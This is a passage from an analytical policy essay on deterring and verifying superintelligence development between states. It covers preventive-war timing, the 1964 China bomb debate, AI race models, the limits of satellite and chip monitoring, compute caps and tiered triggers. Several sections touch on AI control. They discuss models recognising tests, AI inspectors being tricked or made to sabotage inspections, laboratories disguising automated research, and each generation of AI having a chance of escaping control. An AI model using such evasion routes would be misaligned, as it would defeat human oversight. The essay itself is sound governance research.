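On these assumptions, the follower can respond in time only if the leader works at less than about five times the normal pace. The tenfold speedup in *Superintelligence Strategy* and the sign-off laboratory's seventeenfold speedup are both too fast. At the slow end of the table, a leader working at 1.2 times the normal pace needs more than twelve years to get far enough ahead. Theft of the leader's models would lengthen these times, though Delaney notes that China might lack the chips to make full use of the stolen models.

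In the table, the leader reaches its full pace on the first day. If its pace instead rose to twice normal that day and then doubled every six months, its lead would become decisive after almost 13 months. A follower that took seven months to respond would still have nearly six left. A gradual acceleration can therefore leave the follower time to act when a sudden one would not. But at the end of those seven months the leader would be only about 15 months ahead, and its government could plausibly attribute its recent progress to an unusually good year.

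A state can give itself more time to act by preparing in advance. Delaney suggests contingency plans, so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's AI development. If preparation cut the time to decide and act from three months to one, the trailing state could respond to a leading state working at up to seven times the normal pace. Such plans could also alarm a rival that found out about them, and a government with an attack ready has less time to discover that the attack isn't needed.

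### China's first atomic bomb

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the American debate over China's nuclear programme as one of their precedents. It shows how a government acted when it had years in which to take preventive action. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records to reconstruct the debate from 1960 to 1964 in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

President Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave threat. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed possible responses, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. That July, Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's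 president, proposed raids by Nationalist commandos, but American officials doubted that the raids would succeed.

Robert Johnson of the State Department's policy planning staff argued that a Chinese bomb would matter less than Kennedy feared. A small arsenal would do little to change the military balance, because the United States could destroy China without being destroyed in return. An attack on China's nuclear plants would be very damaging politically and might miss plants that American intelligence had not found. China could then rebuild and would have a stronger case for wanting the bomb.

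On 15 September 1964, senior officials under President Lyndon Johnson decided against an unprovoked American attack at that time, preferring to let China carry out its test. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, or an attack if the United States found itself at war with China for some other reason. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador later that month but got no encouragement. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

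Powell's condition helps to explain this restraint. A nuclear test is a clear threshold, but the shift in power after China's test was slow. China did not have a missile that could reach the continental United States until about 1980. Officials who expected such a slow shift had little reason to risk a war over the first explosion, and the risk looked larger without Soviet help.

Poor intelligence was another reason for caution. In late August 1964, American analysts did not expect China to test a bomb before the end of the year, but it did so seven weeks later. They had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so a strike on the plant they suspected of making plutonium might not have delayed the test.

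The case suggests that a superpower will consider crippling a rival's strategic programme but will not necessarily do so. The United States was far stronger than China, had years to act and faced a more recognisable threshold than any in AI research. It still held back because the officials who prevailed doubted that an attack would achieve enough and did not think the bomb would do enough harm to warrant one. MAIM's supporters can reply that superintelligence would shift power much further and faster, but Chinese or American leaders would have to believe this before the shift happened.

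### Power shifts that nobody can see clearly

In the China case, American officials knew that their rival was trying to build a bomb. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines what happens when a government is unsure whether its rival is doing so. The paper treats large shifts in power mainly as the result of decisions to arm, especially with nuclear weapons. A state can foresee that such a decision might provoke an attack.

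Preventive war would be rare if states could see whether their rivals were arming. A state that expected an attack would not start a weapons programme, so its rivals would have no reason to attack. If the signs are ambiguous, however, a state may hope to finish a programme in secret, and its rivals may attack on suspicion, even when there is no programme, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

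Such an attack can be rational given the available evidence. Suppose attacking would do a government 30 units of harm and a rival's finished project would do it 100. If the attack is certain to work, it is worthwhile once the government thinks the project is more than 30% likely to exist. A government that attacked at probabilities just above 30% would find no project nearly 70% of the time.

This supports the openness that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, since rivals can deter a decision they can see. The argument applies less well to gradual AI development, because a government could gain a monopoly without deciding to seek one. Its rivals would then have to judge how its programme would develop as well as what it already contained.

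### Models of states racing to build advanced AI

Two recent models describe what states do when nobody stops the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, models two states deciding when to deploy AGI. The race has already started, so each assumes that the other will deploy if it waits. A state that holds back remains exposed to both domination and ruin.

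The central result is that the severity of a catastrophe does not affect the decision. Suppose a safe deployment is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and that either side's AI has an even chance of causing a catastrophe, which gives both sides a payoff of −1,000. A state's expected payoff is −450 if it deploys first and −500 if it lets its rival deploy first. Deploying first is better by 50, and the difference would be the same if the catastrophe's payoff were −2,000 or −10,000.

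The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which competitors deploy even though they expect it to leave them worse off. The region grows with the size of the catastrophe, because a worse catastrophe gives more deployments an expected loss but discourages none of them. The paper therefore predicts that smaller disasters will not frighten competitors into stopping, since the winner would still take the whole prize.

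The result assumes that a state can do nothing about its rival's deployment, but under MAIM it can try sabotage. If the waiting state has a 10% chance of stopping its rival this way, its expected result improves from −500 to −450, the same as deploying first. If the loss from the catastrophe is 2,000, a 5% chance is enough. The size of the catastrophe now matters a great deal, but a larger one encourages the state to attack its rival as well as to hold back its own project. These figures leave out the risk that sabotage leads to war.

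*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes two remedies, making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. A large enough liability or share can close the suicide region. Sharing also reduces the motive for preventive war, since a state that expects part of the gains has less to fear from losing the race. But a state with a monopoly could break its promise to share, so the promise would have to take effect while the other states could still enforce it, for example by giving them a stake in the project or control over some of its chips.

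Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful conclusion with an earlier RAND model. In it, states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible, because fear of catastrophe may keep states from starting a race but do little to stop one in which each already expects the other to finish.

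*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, also finds that a large enough catastrophe can make restraint rational. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in its model, and pausing gives the greatest possible safety. The model then varies four things:

- how far one state is ahead;
- how much the winner gains over the loser;
- how bad a loss of control would be, compared with the value of winning safely;
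- how uncertain the states are about whether they can build superintelligence.

If the harm from losing control is great enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it is small, both race, which is most likely when they are almost level. Between these cases, both may prefer a mutual pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other races in the hope of overtaking it. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain, and so does moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

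The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose questions did not match the model exactly. According to the preprint, the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but growing concern about AI is widening it. In both of the recent models, one side wins a prize, and states cannot choose sabotage. If AI instead gave the leading state a modest advantage that grew each year, its advantage at any one time would be smaller, which in the moratorium model makes a pause easier to sustain. It would also reduce the reason for a preventive attack, provided the advantage grew slowly enough.

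### Whether governments would attack

Rendall and colleagues, writing in autumn 2026, accept that states have historically fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They give several reasons to doubt that AI would lead to such a war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to eliminate a rival's programme. The two leading countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless.

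The first of these reasons could disappear quickly if AI did something frightening. The others would remain, and they apply more strongly to missile strikes than to hidden sabotage. Rendall and colleagues allow that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because so many of the world's advanced chips come from there.

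States with weaker AI programmes may have a stronger motive for preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia, with a poor AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. China can hope to catch up if progress is slow, but a state without a significant programme falls further behind at any pace, so gradual progress by others does less to reduce its motive to attack.

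Rendall and colleagues think the leading powers would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's best AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. They might also have the least time to act then. In the earlier example, a project running at ten times the normal pace gains a decisive lead in just over three months, while its rival needs four months to notice it.

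## What a rival state could observe and verify

The earlier examples assumed that a government with four months to notice a dangerous project would have something to notice. From outside, a government can see much of what AI research uses, including buildings, electricity and chips. To tell whether a recursion had started, it would also need to know who or what does the research, how far the algorithms have improved and what particular chips are working on, and it can't see any of these.

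### What shows from outside

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Tracking the chips afterwards is harder. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but the datacenters it has catalogued hold only 15% of them. Epoch looked only for very large sites, so a fuller search would find more, though Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

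Satellite images reveal datacenters mainly by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. The table gives size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | What a satellite can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Probably a datacenter |
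| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket | Hard to distinguish from other buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Nothing distinctive |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that searches satellite images found every datacenter above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Electricity records are also limited, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power day and night, as datacenters do.

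Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared datacenters. This is true of the huge sites where companies now train their best models, provided nobody disguises them. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

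Much research needs far fewer chips than that. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing power than eight H100s provide. AIs doing the research would also need chips to run on. If one chip could run ten of them, to take an illustrative figure, the 10,000 AI researchers in *Superintelligence Strategy* would need 1,000 chips and about a megawatt of power, too little for a satellite to pick out.

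A developer can't do everything at that scale, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. It eventually needs a big cluster to test them and to train the next model. A rival would probably see that cluster, but it would look like those that other companies use to train ordinary products.

### Why a recursion could look like ordinary use

A developer could run a recursion without a secret site, in a publicly known datacenter that also serves paying customers. An AI improving a training algorithm and an AI repairing a bank's software both read code, write code and run tests, and they might be copies of the same model on neighbouring chips.

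Measuring the chips would not help much. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think even a large training run would be hard to recognise from its power consumption if a well-resourced state were disguising it. Automated research, like customer service, is mostly inference, which means running an already trained model. The two differ in what the AIs read and write, which a power meter can't show.

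The staff could also remain. At the sign-off laboratory, people come to work every day and approve what the AIs have done, so anyone watching the building would see the same cars in the car park as before.

A rival might detect a recursion from its results, if a country's models began to improve faster than expected from the chips it has. Scher includes tests for unexplained gains among 28 possible ways to verify limits on research. But inspectors can test only the models they have access to, and a laboratory racing for a monopoly would withhold its best ones. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from the inputs to its development. Scher therefore treats a surprising result as a reason to investigate further.

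Spying could reveal more than satellite images about whether people or AIs are doing the research, because a laboratory's messages and code records show which decisions people made and which they left to AIs. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undisclosed flaw in the messaging service Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But a government relying on such a flaw could lose access as soon as someone fixed it.

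### Arnold's objection and the reply

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM depends on states observing each other's AI progress, and that this is harder than "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, allows. He thinks the paper relies too much on chips, computing power and datacenters. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. R1 surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and a government that only counted chips would have missed it.

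Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to report, and that at least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, some at several sites. Spying can also make progress harder to verify. A state that discovers a spy in its laboratory can't easily tell whether the spy came to check on its progress or to steal its work. It then has good reason to tighten secrecy, and perhaps to spread false reports that it is further behind than it is.

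As a result, a state could sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it takes to be a bid for superintelligence, but China is only setting up a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed. A state that is not close to superintelligence might even attack because it fears that its rival thinks it is close and is about to strike.

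Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this would be true of any race to superintelligence. A frightened government might attack on bad information even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that MAIM would at least add talks about red lines, an agreed escalation ladder and, in time, inspections.

This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work. A rival can't treat a state better for holding back if it can't tell whether that state is holding back or racing. The threat of sabotage may also make observation harder, because a laboratory that expects it has as much reason to keep quiet about its sites as Oracle had in the Gulf.

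Arnold wants governments to track algorithms, model designs and efficient use of data as closely as they track hardware, and to set clear thresholds for action. The broader tracking is sensible, but algorithms, designs and data use are the hardest things to see from outside.

### Answering yes or no

On the threshold picture, an inspector has to decide whether a project is a recursion. Suppose 5% of suspected projects are recursions, and a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. The table shows the results for 1,000 projects.

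| | Test says yes | Test says no |
|---|---|---|
| 50 recursions | 45 | 5 |
| 950 other projects | 95 | 855 |

Of the test's 140 positive results, 45 are correct, or about 32%. That is just above the 30% probability at which the government in the earlier example had reason to attack on suspicion. It would therefore attack after a positive result, and about two times in three it would hit a harmless project.

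A second test with the same error rates would help a lot. If both tests were positive, they would be right 81% of the time, provided their errors were independent. The errors might not be independent, because a company that runs thousands of AI programmers for its customers could cause a false positive on both tests for the same reason.

The same test is much better at clearing projects. Its negative results are correct more than 99% of the time, largely because recursions are rare in the example. A government could therefore use it to remove most suspects from its list, but should seek much stronger evidence before sabotaging any project.

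### Measuring a quantity

If the risk grows gradually, inspectors have to estimate what share of the research AIs are doing and compare it with an agreed limit, because there is no yes-or-no fact to find. Suppose the limit is 50% and the estimates vary around the true share with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 10 points of it.

| True share of research automated | Chance that a reading is above 50% |
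|---|---|
| 30% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 45% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 69% |
| 60% | 84% |
| 70% | 98% |

A project at 45% is within the limit but appears to exceed it 31% of the time, and a project at 55% appears to be within the limit just as often. A cautious government could respond only to readings above 66%. A project exactly at the limit would then have roughly a 5% chance of drawing a mistaken response, but the government would miss a project at 60% nearly three times in four.

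Most of these errors are small, because a laboratory at 45% is not very different from one at 55%. A small response, such as a request for an explanation, does little harm if it is directed at the wrong laboratory. A missile, however, does as much damage to the laboratory at 45% as to a harmless project mistaken for a recursion.

If inspectors averaged four independent readings, they would wrongly judge the project at 45% to be over the limit only 16% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the readings share, such as a habit of counting routine coding as research. A shared error of that kind matters less for tracking a trend, because it cancels out when one year is compared with the next. Random errors still affect the comparison, so if a laboratory's automation rose by 10 points between two inspections, the readings would show a fall about 24% of the time.

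The choice of what to measure could matter more than any of this. The existing figures on research automation come from the laboratories themselves, and they differ because they measure different things. In 2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code but leading only 26% of its research, so the company would have been far over a 50% limit on automation by one measure and far under it by the other. Two governments could have perfect data and still argue about which measure the limit referred to.

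### Whether threats can win inspections

Inspectors inside a laboratory would make fewer mistakes than analysts watching from abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to get inspectors admitted. Abecassis calls this circular in the MIRI critique, because the threat may not work until inspectors are already inside.

A laboratory may still admit inspectors because it fears a mistaken attack, as an earlier section argued, and even a threat based on an inaccurate test can create that fear. If a rival sabotages every project that its test flags, and sabotage causes a loss of 20, a harmless laboratory with a 10% chance of a false alarm has an expected loss of 2. Inspections that cut that chance to 1% would reduce the expected loss to 0.2, so the laboratory should admit inspectors as long as the secrets they might take are worth less than 1.8.

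A laboratory that is running a recursion has no reason to admit inspectors, since they would make discovery more likely, so refusing inspection is evidence of a recursion. Suppose that all 50 recursions refuse inspection and so do 190 of the 950 other projects, perhaps because they have valuable secrets. Among the refusers, the original test flags 45 recursions and 19 harmless projects. A positive result is therefore right 70% of the time among refusers, compared with 32% among all 1,000 projects.

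On the threshold picture, then, a state might escape the circularity even with quite poor intelligence. It would still have to convince its rival that it would act on a positive result, and Abecassis is right that an empty threat achieves nothing. The argument also has a perverse implication, that a government that wants inspections has some reason to appear too ready to act.

Much of the objection returns when progress is gradual. Suppose a laboratory is at 45% automation, under the 50% limit, and inspectors' readings have a standard deviation of only 3 points. Admitting inspectors would cut its risk of a false alarm from 31% to about 5%, which benefits it this year. But if the laboratory expects to reach 55% next year, the inspectors would then have about a 95% chance of detecting the violation, compared with 69% for observers abroad. Expelling them at that point would effectively admit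 the violation, so the laboratory does better to keep them out from the start. Nearly every leading laboratory expects to automate more of its work each year, so few could welcome inspectors without also expecting to slow down.

### What inspectors give away

Even a state that intends to keep its promises may refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. An agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it threatens the security of the inspected side. If no level of monitoring does both, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would gain from restraint. Monitoring can threaten security because information that shows compliance can also reveal other capabilities or targets, according to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff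 in Arms Control*, a Belfer Center notice for a seminar by Vaynman.

An inspector who checks a datacenter's chips also learns how the building gets its power, where its cooling plant is and who guards it, which is most of what a saboteur would want to know. This is less of a problem for MAIM than for most arms control, because MAIM depends on AI projects staying exposed to attack. But both sides have to be about equally exposed, and a state that admitted inspectors first would give its rival better information about targets and get nothing in return.

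A leading country that let inspectors verify its compliance could also lose part of its lead. An inspector who reads a laboratory's training code may learn how to train its model, whereas weighing uranium doesn't teach an inspector how to build a better centrifuge. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. An inspector could memorize some of them.

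*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argues that the severity of this trade-off largely depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how closely the technology is tied into the civilian economy. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies these ideas to biotechnology, where a fermenter may hold beer, a vaccine or a weapon, and the plant around it may contain many commercial secrets. It places the large computing clusters used for frontier AI "uneasily between the cases", since these clusters of thousands of advanced chips are at least physical objects.

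A rival can easily see a cluster, but the research its AIs are doing, like the use of a fermenter, is hard to tell apart from ordinary business. Gradual risk also requires more intrusive inspection. Inspectors might only need to confirm that people are directing the main projects to rule out a huge fleet of AIs working entirely alone. But to distinguish 45% automation from 55%, they would have to examine the work in detail, which would expose far more of the laboratory's secrets.

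### Tools that states could use now

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check on large AI projects. Three rely on people: national intelligence, interviews with staff, and programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers. The other three are security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. States could start using the methods that rely on people with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them.

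Espionage needs no agreement between states, and intelligence agencies already do it. But one state's secret evidence is hard for others to check, and it may not persuade allies or the public that sabotage was justified.

Whistleblowers can report activity that satellites cannot detect. Scher suggests following the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. These programmes work less well against a small, loyal team, and a laboratory that hands its research to AIs needs fewer people who know what it is doing. The tools that are most ready for use today would therefore become less effective as a recursion came closer.

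**On-site inspection** is ready in its simpler forms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding level would include surprise visits, destructive tests on hardware samples and constant monitoring for deception, and the auditing experts whose scale the review uses consider it not yet feasible. States may also hesitate to use their inspection rights. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, with no right of refusal, but no member has yet done so.

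### Tools that need more work

**Chip location** could be verified in two ways, though even perfect location data would not show what the chips were being used for. Inspectors could count the chips in each datacenter and leave cameras to check that none were removed, which Scher and Thiergart think states could do immediately. Or chips could report their own position by measuring how long signals take to travel to and from known places. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify the country, and think a firmware update could add it to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs more secure chips, because each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

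**Monitoring how chips are used** would give a rival more relevant evidence. One proposal is to limit how fast data can pass between groups of chips, so that they can run a trained model for customers (inference) but can't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing technology. The AIs in a recursion could still design algorithms and write code, because that is also inference.

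Inspectors would have to examine what the AIs read and write to detect automated research. Many companies already scan their models' conversations for prohibited uses, and Scher expects that adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. It would be harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the scan covers every copy of the model, including any running at sites the inspector doesn't know about.

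*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and others, would require chips whose use nobody can verify to be switched off, with continued checks that they stay off. The draft compares this arrangement to the rule that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. A datacenter without power cannot run a recursion, but a country would accept such a rule for its own industry only if it greatly feared one.

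**AI inspectors** might ease the trade-off between transparency and security. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that examines a project's code and commands on site and reports only whether the project stays within its declared limits. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Programmers already use AI to review code for ordinary bugs. For inspection, according to Scher, outsiders would have to be sure that the AI saw all the relevant code, and that nobody could trick it into approving something forbidden or make it sabotage the inspection. Two rivals would also have to agree on an AI that neither had tampered with.

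**Embedded evaluators** need no new technology. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes placing full-time auditors in AI laboratories in the same way. They would be well suited to monitoring gradual risk, because people who worked in a laboratory every day could watch tasks pass to the AIs one by one, while a visitor would see only the result. METR's review at Anthropic was a small step towards this, but METR is an American organisation and Anthropic had invited it. The Chinese government would want auditors from a body it trusted, and the American government might not want to give those auditors access to the code.

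Apart from espionage and whistleblowing, most of these tools work only at sites that inspectors know about. Scher considers secret datacenters the hardest problem, especially once AIs are good enough at research that a hidden project needs chips but hardly any human experts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other kinds of enforcement do, because better algorithms and hardware will let developers do the same dangerous work in smaller buildings.

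## Triggers and agreements suited to gradual risk

If states cannot tell when automated research becomes dangerous, they could limit something easier to measure, or respond more strongly as the danger grows. They could also develop superintelligence jointly, or try to make one country's lead less frightening to the others.

### Limits on chips and computing power

In the MIRI critique, Abecassis suggests moving the red line back to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters. Both are far easier for rivals to observe than research is. The aim would then be to prevent advanced AI development altogether, which he accepts would delay some of its benefits.

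*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives numerical values for such limits. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

| Activity | Size | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
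| Any other training | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Any training | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 | Only in monitored facilities |

The limits support one another. Running at half their full speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone trying to train a forbidden model sooner would need a larger cluster, and inspectors or intelligence agencies would look for undeclared clusters. The response to a breach would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could extend to sabotaging the project as a last resort. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called in 2023 for states to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce a moratorium.

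The draft agreement also avoids arguments about intentions by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company could not defend itself by saying it only wanted a better product.

The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold is arbitrary, and proposals differ on where to set it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Bilge to reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for an international laboratory, with a further threshold at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A plan by Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a similar body. An arbitrary threshold can still work if both sides accept it, as when the superpowers agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

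### What the limits would cost and how they would erode

Some models that people already use took more computation to train than the proposed ban would allow. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. Companies could keep running such models, but they could not train new ones on that scale or improve the old ones much. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and his co-authors also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that secrets might leak during inspections, and that governments might abuse their new powers over chips and researchers.

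Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. The draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The next table applies that rate to a model that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Years of further progress | Training needed (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
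| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 54 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6 days |

After a little over four years, a developer could train an equally capable model without asking anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress.

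*Taking control* (2023) also proposed an initial ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, to be revised as algorithms improved. MIRI's team chose the same threshold two years later. If this trend held, a training run of that size could by then achieve what would have taken nine times as much compute in 2023.

The draft agreement therefore also bans research into more efficient training. Its technical director could lower the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If some of the banned research continued anyway, the limits would become looser in practice every year that the two countries failed to agree on lowering them. A schedule of automatic reductions would be safer, because the reductions would continue unless both countries agreed to stop them.

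The draft has also become outdated quickly. Written in November 2025, it restricts training more than use because it assumes that nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. It accepts that AIs able to automate much of AI research would require controls on use too. By August 2026, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its research. If existing models can soon do most AI research, only the research ban would stop them from looking for better algorithms, and that ban is the hardest part to verify.

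### A scale with three levels

States could instead limit automation directly and respond to it in steps. Suppose they agree on the following scale, where the speeds come from the bottleneck formula with AIs working at 100 times human pace.

| Share of research that AIs do | Speed of research | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | Up to 1.7 times normal | The laboratory reports its figures to other states |
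| 40–70% | 1.7 to 3.3 times normal | Foreign evaluators work in the laboratory, and rivals get access to its best models |
| Above 70% | More than 3.3 times normal | The laboratory suspends automated research or faces sabotage |

The top line is set at 70% to leave time for a response. At 3.3 times the normal pace, the leader in the earlier example of a preventive window would take about 13 months to gain a decisive lead. A rival that needs seven months to respond would then have six months to spare, but with a line at 80% it would have less than one. The scale also covers the sign-off laboratory.

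A threat to send evaluators is more credible than a threat to send missiles. Access to models also compensates the rival for its weaker position, which is a condition for peace in Powell's analysis of shifting power. If each small step brought a developer 10 units of benefit but required it to give up 12 in shared technology and restrictions, it would have no reason to advance in small steps.

The scale still has an abrupt threshold, because a laboratory at 71% would face a far harsher response than one at 69%. States could make the response more gradual by tightening restrictions with every percentage point and threatening sabotage only if a laboratory refused to comply. An act that everyone could see, such as expelling the evaluators, would then trigger sabotage, and no state would have to justify an attack by a difference of two percentage points.

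### How a laboratory could cheat

A laboratory could lower its measured automation by adding human work. If AIs do 80 out of 100 units of research, their share is 80%. If the laboratory then pays people to do 60 units of pointless work, the share falls to 50%, and the laboratory drops a level without slowing down. It could also credit people with AI work they only approved, or move the AIs that do its research to another company.

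Measuring the rate of progress would catch only some of these tricks. If states limited research to an average of twice the normal pace over a year, a laboratory could work at ten times the normal pace for one month and at the normal pace for the other eleven, and still comply with an average of 1.75 times the normal pace. Averaging over a shorter period would expose the burst, but ordinary variation would set off more false alarms. A laboratory could also keep its best model secret, so that evaluators saw only its slower public progress.

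The definition of "normal" matters even more. If states allow each year's research to be 50% faster than the year before, a laboratory can reach more than eleven times its original pace in six years without breaking the speed limit. To prevent this, states would have to measure speed against a fixed starting point.

States could use several measures and act on the highest reading, so that a cheat would have to manipulate all of them. This would also subject honest laboratories to more false alarms. If three independent measures each had a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 27%. That might be tolerable if an alarm led to a visit from evaluators, but not if it led to an attack.

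### A recursion under joint supervision

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the standoff will eventually lead to a slow recursion that several states supervise together. This arrangement would limit the speed of research and keep any one state from monopolising the results. Supervisors inside the project could notice a breach, and the states could stop it with a joint off-switch, which the paper mentions only briefly.

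Hendrycks and colleagues want the project to accept very little risk, and cite a precedent from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Arthur Compton decided that the first atomic test could go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million. Physicists could estimate that chance from known laws, but nobody has comparable laws for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that developers could not repeatedly test the later stages of a recursion without risking disaster.

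Small risks would also add up. If each generation of AI carried a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance of an escape over 20 generations would be 18%. Keeping the total risk within Compton's limit would require a risk below about one in seven million for each generation. A supervisor could allow slightly more risk each time without ever making a decision that looked reckless.

A joint project would remove some of the pressure to hurry, but every member would also learn how to build the most advanced AI. A state that left could then start a faster recursion from the same point. The project would therefore need limits on computing power outside it, as in the plans by Bilge and by Miotti and Wasil. Hendrycks and colleagues class one such idea, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory, as a variant of the monopoly strategy they reject. However, the end state they propose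 has much in common with it.

It is unclear how states would get from mutual threats to a joint project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the move from sabotage to a verified agreement among its open research questions, and suggests that credible promises of non-aggression or shared benefits might help. It recommends that states first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development everywhere, whether or not they have decided to use it. This suits a gradual danger in one respect, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is today could still agree that they should be able to stop it, though they would have to settle later when to do so.

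### Reassurance by the leading state

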